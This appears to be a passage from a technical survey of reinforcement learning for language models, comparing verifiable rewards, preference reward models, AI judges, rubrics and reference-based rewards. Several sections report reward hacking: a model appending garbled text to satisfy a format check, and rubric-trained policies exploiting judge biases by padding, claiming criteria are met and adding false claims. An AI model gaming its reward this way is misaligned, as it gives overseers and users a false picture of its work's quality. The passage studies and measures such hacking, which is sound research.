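Some of R1-Zero's faults now look less like an unavoidable result of pure RL. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-trillion-parameter base model on mathematics without human-written reasoning. They had similar problems at first, including repetitive, hard-to-follow reasoning. In a trial with a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, the format reward checked only the tags around the reasoning, and the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. The researchers fixed this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly after the answer.

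To make the reasoning shorter, the researchers took the shortest correct solution to each problem and had the model remove any parts it identified as redundant. They fine-tuned the base model on these solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning. This procedure is another preference written as a rule, in this case a preference for brevity. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after its first stage of reinforcement learning and 93.5% after the second.

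The larger model also began to divide its work into labelled steps without being rewarded for it, while the 104-billion-parameter model had needed a hand-designed reward to produce structured text. On 90 AIME problems, a judging model rated the larger model's working as easier to follow than that of four other recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Tang and colleagues infer that human readers would agree, but they did not test this. The working also contained mild swearing and remarks such as "brain fart", which the researchers trace to internet forums. All their benchmarks were in mathematics, so the improvement in readability doesn't show that the model can handle advice or conversation.

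Later work confirms the gap in chat but suggests that closing it doesn't require demonstrations. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-8B-Base and skipped SFT. One run used only reasoning questions with verifiable rewards. Another added everyday prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored the responses with a reward model trained to reflect human preferences.

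| Benchmark, after 450 steps | Reasoning questions only | Reasoning and everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.5 | 84.8 |

The two runs were about equally good at reasoning, but the one with everyday prompts scored 13 points higher on Arena-Hard. With longer training, the mixed recipe reached 86.2, compared with 79.6 for Qwen's own chat model of the same size, which Qwen had trained to imitate larger models and which was tested with its reasoning mode off. The researchers didn't test against Qwen's model with reasoning on, so the result doesn't show that the mixed recipe would beat it in that mode.

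When Zeng and colleagues trained the model on everyday prompts alone, using only the preference reward, it reasoned very little and exploited the reward. Mixing in verifiable questions helped, but the answers to everyday prompts kept getting longer while the reasoning hardly changed. The researchers therefore penalized answers that were too long, or much longer than the reasoning before them.

The base model makes a large difference too. General-Reasoner, an earlier project that used only questions with reference answers, scored 38.3 on Arena-Hard with a 7-billion-parameter model and 76.5 with a 14-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3. R1-Zero's chat scores are therefore a poor guide to what pure RL would produce from a newer base model. Zeng and colleagues reached 89.3 from the same 14-billion-parameter base with their mixed recipe. But that recipe, like DeepSeek's final stage, added both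 everyday prompts and a preference reward, so the higher score can't be credited to the reward alone.

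## Controlled experiments that exchange the verifier and the reward model

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, changed the prompts and the reward one at a time to separate the effect of everyday prompts from the effect of a preference reward. They kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed.

Most of the runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's base model with 4 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of PPO, with no demonstrations and no KL penalty. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly in science and engineering), or everyday requests from the public UltraFeedback collection. For mathematics and web questions, either a verifier or a reward model scored the responses. The everyday requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score those responses. The reward model was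 Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model trained on preference data, and it had no access to the reference answers.

In the table, MATH500 and AIME test mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test chat, with another model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, as the judge.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
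| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
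| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts with a preference reward nearly matched verifier training at mathematics. The gap on MATH500 was three problems out of 500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Verifier training scored 2.6 points higher on the harder AIME problems. Even that lead is uncertain, because two runs of the same recipe differed by 1.5 points on AIME when only the random seed changed.

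Training with a verifier on mathematics also made the model much better at chat. It produced 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval that training with the reward model on chat prompts did, and 71% of the improvement on Arena-Hard. But the remaining gap is large, and no verifier run closed it.

### Changing only the reward

Two of the runs used the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered MATH500 by 1 point and raised AlpacaEval by 4.4. On web questions, the same replacement raised AlpacaEval by 12.7 points and Arena-Hard by 7.8, and lowered HumanEval by 6.

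A reward model can score a solution to a competition problem on little besides whether it is correct and easy to follow. Answers to a question about economics or history can also differ in what they explain and what they leave out, so a model can learn more from a preference reward on such questions.

Changing the prompts while keeping the reward model had a larger effect, raising the AlpacaEval score from 34.3 with mathematics prompts to 61.2 with chat prompts. The chat run scored 31 points higher than the mathematics run with a verifier. About 4 of those points came from changing the reward and 27 from changing the prompts. The reward model still mattered, because there was no other way to score the chat prompts.

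### Why verifier training helps chat, and where it stops

Some of the chat improvement from verifier training probably comes from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after verifier training on mathematics. A model has to reach a final answer to earn a verifier's reward, and stopping after an answer is also useful in conversation.

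If that explanation is right, a model that already behaves like an assistant should gain much less. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training on mathematics with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. DeepSeek-R1's second checkpoint fits the same pattern, since more training on verifiable problems did little for a model that had already learned from demonstrations.

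The gain from training on mathematics also levelled off early. The AlpacaEval score was 27.2 after five passes through the problems, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. With web questions, the score was still rising at the end, from 31.2 to 35.1 over the last five passes.

A much larger project, General-Reasoner, suggests that more verifiable questions would not have closed the gap. It turned web material from many fields into questions with reference answers, and used a small language model to check whether a final answer matched the reference. Its 4-billion-parameter model trained on 230,000 prompts and took about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 27 for each of Yin and colleagues' runs. The model scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, although the training settings differed, so this is not a controlled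 comparison.

Training on demonstrations did worse here than training with either reward. After SFT on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of model-written dialogues, the base model's Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6. LIMA had succeeded with only 1,000 examples, so the quality of the demonstrations probably matters more than their number.

### Using both rewards

A developer can use different rewards for different kinds of prompts. When half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, replacing the reward model with the verifier on the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 and the AIME score from 12.9 to 14.1. The Arena-Hard score barely changed, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.0 to 46.5.

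Yin and colleagues also tried the two rewards one after the other.

| First stage, then second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web questions with verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

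Starting with verified mathematics gave the best mathematics score of any 4-billion-parameter run, though the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others. All four training orders kept the Arena-Hard score near 80.

The AlpacaEval differences are harder to interpret because the benchmark's correction for response length can change scores a lot. The run on chat alone won 68.8% of comparisons before the correction and 61.2% after it, while the run on half mathematics and half chat fell from 68.1% to 54.0%. The order of stages may therefore have affected the length of responses more than their quality.

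### How well the result holds up

The pattern was the same with a base model twice the size, Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 68.4 on MATH500 and 14.2 on AlpacaEval before training. Training on mathematics with the verifier raised these scores to 82.4 and 35.6, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 81.0 and 63.6.

A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave every model lower scores but again ranked the chat run first. On AlpacaEval, it gave the chat run 21.9 and the mathematics run 8.9, a gap of 13 points compared with 31 with the first judge. On Arena-Hard, the gap fell from 15 points to 8. The chat run also led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, with 77.0 against 62.8.

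However, both judges were language models, and nobody asked people which responses they preferred. A reward model and a judging model may share preferences that many users don't have. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and none of the models used long reasoning. Every test had a single turn, so the results don't show whether either reward teaches a model to ask the user useful questions or keep track of a request over a long conversation.

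The reward model had also learned human preferences before any of these runs began. The experiments therefore show that a developer can train a small chat model without collecting new human labels, but not without using human preferences at all. The only reinforcement learning runs without a preference reward were the verifier runs, and those levelled off.

### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

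Verifiable rewards made long reasoning before an answer common, but such reasoning doesn't require them. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models write out a plan before responding to ordinary requests. A preference reward model then scored only the response. For each model that reasoned first, they trained another the same way but without the reasoning. They used about 7,500 real user requests, and most models first learned the format from 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

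With GRPO as the training algorithm, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by between 3 and 8 points for the four models that had first been trained on examples. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 35.8 without reasoning and 44.0 with it. Preference training itself contributed more to that model's score, raising the version without reasoning from 18.5 before reinforcement learning to 35.8 after it.

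Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method directly to base models. They compared the resulting models with public ones that had learned to reason from mathematics, including SimpleRL-Zoo, which another team had trained from the same base model by pure RL. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means the responses were about as good as GPT-4's.

| Training from Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
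|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics with verifier (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| Preference reward, no reasoning | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Preference reward, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |

This looks much like Yin and colleagues' result. Training on mathematics alone greatly improved chat, and a preference reward improved it further, except in creative writing, where the mathematics model did about as well as the models with a preference reward. The two teams used different data and settings, so small gaps in this table mean little.

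The choice of reward model had a large effect. For Llama-3.1-8B already trained on the Gemini examples, the chat average rose from 11.5 to 39.0 with Skywork-V2 but only to 14.8 with ArmoRM, an older reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the larger one when all three were trained on the same preference data. The quality of the preference data therefore seems to matter more than the size of the reward model.

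Training with preference rewards worsened performance on instructions that a program could have checked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 75.6 to 57.1 on IFEval after the full training with reasoning, and to 61.2 without reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

Math scores usually improved during the preference stage, even though the prompts were conversational. Without reasoning, the Llama model rose from 28.8 to 50.6 on MATH-500, above the 45.2 it had scored before any of this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 54.0 to 65.8, but this recovered only part of the drop caused by training on the Gemini examples, since the released model had scored 74.6.

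### What pass@k measures

Surprisingly, a reward with no access to the answers can improve a model's mathematics almost as much as a verifier can. One explanation is that neither reward teaches the model much mathematics, and both make it use an ability it already had. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly using pass@k, a measure by which a model passes a problem if at least one of its k attempts is correct.

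To estimate it, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random set of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But in 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50% after training.

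Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 450 steps, pass@1 on new problems of the same kind rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

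They concluded that RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not add new ones. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A small KL penalty, which in principle should preserve the base model's range of solutions, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k throughout, so demonstrations added something the rewards had not.

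These were public models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had fairly short training runs. The results show what the recipes of early 2025 did, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning could do with more computing power.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

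The proposed explanation is that clipping, the rule that keeps each GRPO update small, can favour behaviour that the model already produces often, even when the reward carries no information. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they never run, and spurious rewards raised the share of responses that do this from 65% to more than 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

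*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, gives two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that the model may have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second is that the clipping effect may be too small to matter and the strength of the starting model may decide the result, which would explain why random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family.

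The instructions in the prompt may also account for part of the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although neither version contained a problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

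Some reported gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including "Spurious Rewards", with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no further training.

The correct reward still did better than the random one on Qwen2.5-Math, so these results don't make a verifier useless. But a higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the particular reward it received.

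### Longer training and correct reasoning

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. NVIDIA reports that *ProRL*, its method for much longer training runs, found strategies the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of training steps, the gains shrank and performance stalled or even declined.

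The choice of problems may matter more than the length of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on those problems but never pass@128. When the reinforcement learning problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%.

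Reinforcement learning could also carry a skill over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if the models had already seen some examples of that setting. Simple examples making up 1% of the pretraining data were enough, but 0.1% was not. This agrees with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem that a reward for the final answer works only where the base model already has some chance of success. It may also explain why Yue and colleagues saw so little new ability, if pretraining had already covered most of their test problems well.

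Another reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied misleading answers) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

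Wen and colleagues' theory explains how rewarding correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time, and the model produces each equally often. The average reward is 0.6. Sound reasoning earns 0.3 more than average and flawed reasoning 0.3 less, so training favours sound reasoning without anyone checking it. The effect disappears if a flawed way of reasoning gives the right answer just as often, and they suggest that human feedback may be essential in such cases. In their training run, many correct answers to the easier questions still came from flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

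Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's correct solutions to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They also saw the base model overtake the RLVR-trained model in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. In the later version of their reply, published in 2026, Wen and colleagues report that RLVR can extend what a model can solve in programming as well as mathematics. The two teams therefore still disagree about the facts in programming, and a better definition of pass@k won't settle that.

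### Whether existing ability explains the transfer

If Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve most of MATH500 but often made careless mistakes or failed to finish, any reward that favours complete, careful answers would raise its score. A preference reward model favours such answers, and it may also recognise some wrong answers. This would explain why all the runs in the first table finished within about 2 points of each other on MATH500. It would also explain why training on mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, raised the programming score by 24 points.

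The amount of data needed supports the same conclusion. With only 1,000 chat prompts, Yin and colleagues reached 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval, and using 5,000 prompts added little to either score. The AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8 to 61.2, although the runs with more prompts also trained for more rounds.

Yin and colleagues interpret the gains as a real improvement in reasoning. Most of the mistakes that disappeared on MATH500 were errors of reasoning rather than format. Over three years of AIME problems, pass@32 was 33.3% for the base model, 36.7% after chat training and 38.9% after verifier training on mathematics. But more reliable use of an existing ability would also reduce reasoning errors, and 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up. On AIME 2026 alone, the base model was ahead of both trained models at 32 attempts, by two or three problems out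 of 30.

None of their runs used a random reward as a control. If random rewards also brought this base model close to 79 on MATH500, the near tie between the verifier and the reward model would reveal very little about either.

The tie may also disappear with longer training. Each of these runs sampled about 61,000 responses, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training sampled more than 5 million. A mathematics verifier can keep giving accurate rewards over a run of that length, but DeepSeek used its helpfulness reward for only 400 steps to avoid reward hacking.

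## Experiments with AI judges, rubrics and reference answers

Developers can build a preference reward without asking people to compare responses. People can instead write principles or criteria for a language model to apply, or supply a good answer against which a program can measure others, though one recent method needs neither. Developers often present such rewards as a way to make open-ended tasks verifiable, which would let a policy train on advice and writing for as long as it can on mathematics. That would be true only if the policy had to write better responses to raise its score.

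### Comparisons by a language model

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with 16 short principles. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, the model wrote two responses to each of about 183,000 prompts. A language model read each pair with one of the principles, and its probabilities for the two options served as the label. The reward model learned from these pairs and from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it was less evasive when it refused.

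The following year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a closer comparison in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons by Google's PaLM 2 language model, then trained a policy against each. On summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they split evenly. In the harmlessness test, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy.

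This is still unusually good evidence, because people judged the results and the baseline was an ordinary preference reward model. Most later studies lack human judges, such a baseline, or both. But a reader can see most of what matters in a short summary, so the tie may not extend to medical or legal advice. DeepSeek later used the same approach to train R1's helpfulness reward.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

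A judge asked which of two responses is better has to decide what "better" means each time. A rubric settles part of that in advance, with a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight w and have a language model decide whether the response meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0):

reward = sum of w × c over all criteria / sum of w

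One of their training questions describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is risky. GPT-4o wrote a rubric from that answer. The table scores two invented responses on four of the rubric's seven criteria, using the weights from the experiments. Response A works through the formula and urges caution, but recommends 400 milliequivalents. Response B gives the reference answer's dose and the reason for it in two sentences.

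| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement with the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

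Training on these criteria would favour the response with the wrong dose. Giving the dose a weight above 1.3 would reverse the order, but someone would first have to notice the problem. If Response A also invented a drug interaction, its score would stay the same, because no criterion covers that. The dose treated as correct comes from the reference answer, so an error there would carry over into the scoring.

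Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 of these conversations, which let them compare the physicians' rubrics with ones written by a model.

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 other conversations |
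|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a model-written rubric. Using the reference to write the rubric added another 4 points, matching the result with human-written rubrics. In all the rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single overall rating. This worked better in the main experiments than adding up weighted verdicts, so the most successful version still relied on a language model's overall judgement.

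None of the baselines was a preference reward model. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main experiments, so the trained policy may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The best rubric method beat plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, where the answers are multiple choice and a judge has much less influence.

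### Rubrics compared with preference reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with preference reward models as ways to choose training data. The researchers took 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read several responses of varying quality and wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail. The same model scored new responses on each question, averaging 25 attempts, with help from a short program when code could check the answer exactly. The researchers used the weighted scores to pick the preferred response in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also used pairs chosen by two preference reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork, and by the Qwen judge without a checklist.

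| What chose the preferred response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The title's claim holds for the first three benchmarks, which test explicit constraints. Both preference reward models lowered the IFEval score here, a drop that Bhaskar and colleagues also saw, but the checklist did not. Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on the ordinary requests in Arena-Hard and clearly better on those in AlpacaEval. A checklist drawn up from the request seems to teach a model to do everything the user asked, while a preference reward seems to teach it more about what makes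 one acceptable answer nicer to read than another.

Later projects have put more work into the criteria. In *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro draft criteria for about 110,000 prompts. A model merges the drafts, then adds harder criteria based on what sets the best responses apart. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on high-scoring responses and then trained it with the rubric reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2, and its score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 5.2 to 74.4. When they rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, so the criteria matter a great deal. They compared their models with commercial ones, with other rubric-trained models and with Qwen's own chat versions, but not with the same base model trained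 on a preference reward.

People had a larger part in the rubrics of *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describe how a small web application should behave. An application earns 0 if it has a format or source-code error, 0.1 if it would fail when run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it works, depending on which requirements it violates. Training with this reward raised the pass rate of a 124-billion-parameter model on MiniAppBench to 41.25%, 14.4 points higher than after SFT alone. Such a rubric is about as close to a verifier as a rubric gets, since one can check whether clicking a button opens a panel. But the training reward came from a model that inferred the application's behavior from its code.

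In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model write checklists of criteria from recorded conversations in which an assistant used tools such as search engines. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these checklists scored 8 to 12 points higher than its SFT counterpart on three tool-use benchmarks. But the criteria describe what the recorded assistant did, so an equally good approach might fail some of them.

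### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with one criterion and a weight of 1. This is correct algebraically, but in RLVR c usually comes from a program, while in a rubric it comes from a model's judgment of whether a response "explains" or "justifies" something. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases, for example by writing more or by assuring the judge that it has met the criteria.

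Early in the checklist study, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response answer the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit its tone to the context. This requirement calls for the kind of broad quality judgement that checklists were supposed to break into smaller parts.

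Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often policies exploit the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics from RubricHub, with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

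| Training judge | Agreement with the three models before training (medicine, science) | Wrong new marks, medicine | Wrong new marks, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Most of the new marks from the weaker judge, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, were wrong by the end of training. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving throughout.

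Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims the response never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors.

A second experiment is more troubling because it concerns cases in which the judge applies the rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for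 relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The rubrics' content may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% went to criteria that checked that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and included more false claims. Listing what a good answer should mention is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. Models may also be bad at writing criteria that check for faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change.

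These results are limited because no person compared the answers, each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the type of criterion and the loss of quality is only a correlation. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same reversal on HealthBench prompts, where the rubric score had risen throughout training. A high HealthBench score such as RubricHub's 69.3 is therefore weaker evidence of good medical advice than it appears.

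Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy improved and stopped narrowing around the point where the three models' scores peaked. The weaker judge's scores kept rising, so they gave no reason to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each step, which makes any one list harder to exploit, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. However, removing criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, and repairing a rubric depends on someone or something spotting the fault.

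### Measuring distance from a good answer

Reference-based rewards don't use a judge during training. The simplest ones use BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. BLEU works poorly for advice because two good answers may share few phrases.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compare only the important words in a response and a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference answers, identifies their key points and picks out keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. The content reward depends on the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. Suppose the reference has three keywords, each used once. A response with all three in order scores 1. If it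 swaps the first two, it scores 2/3, and if it uses every keyword twice, it scores at most 3/6. A separate style reward comes from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

The division discourages padding. When Jiang and colleagues counted keywords without it, the policy wrote extremely long responses to include as many as possible, and its average score on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

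Their main comparison covers most of the alternatives, including a preference reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) and a judge with rubrics modelled on those of Gunjal and colleagues. RLPR rewards the policy's reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. All the runs below started from Qwen2.5-7B and used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
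|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference answers (SFT) | 30.0 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| BLEU | 19.9 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RLPR | 31.9 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Judge with rubrics | 31.6 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
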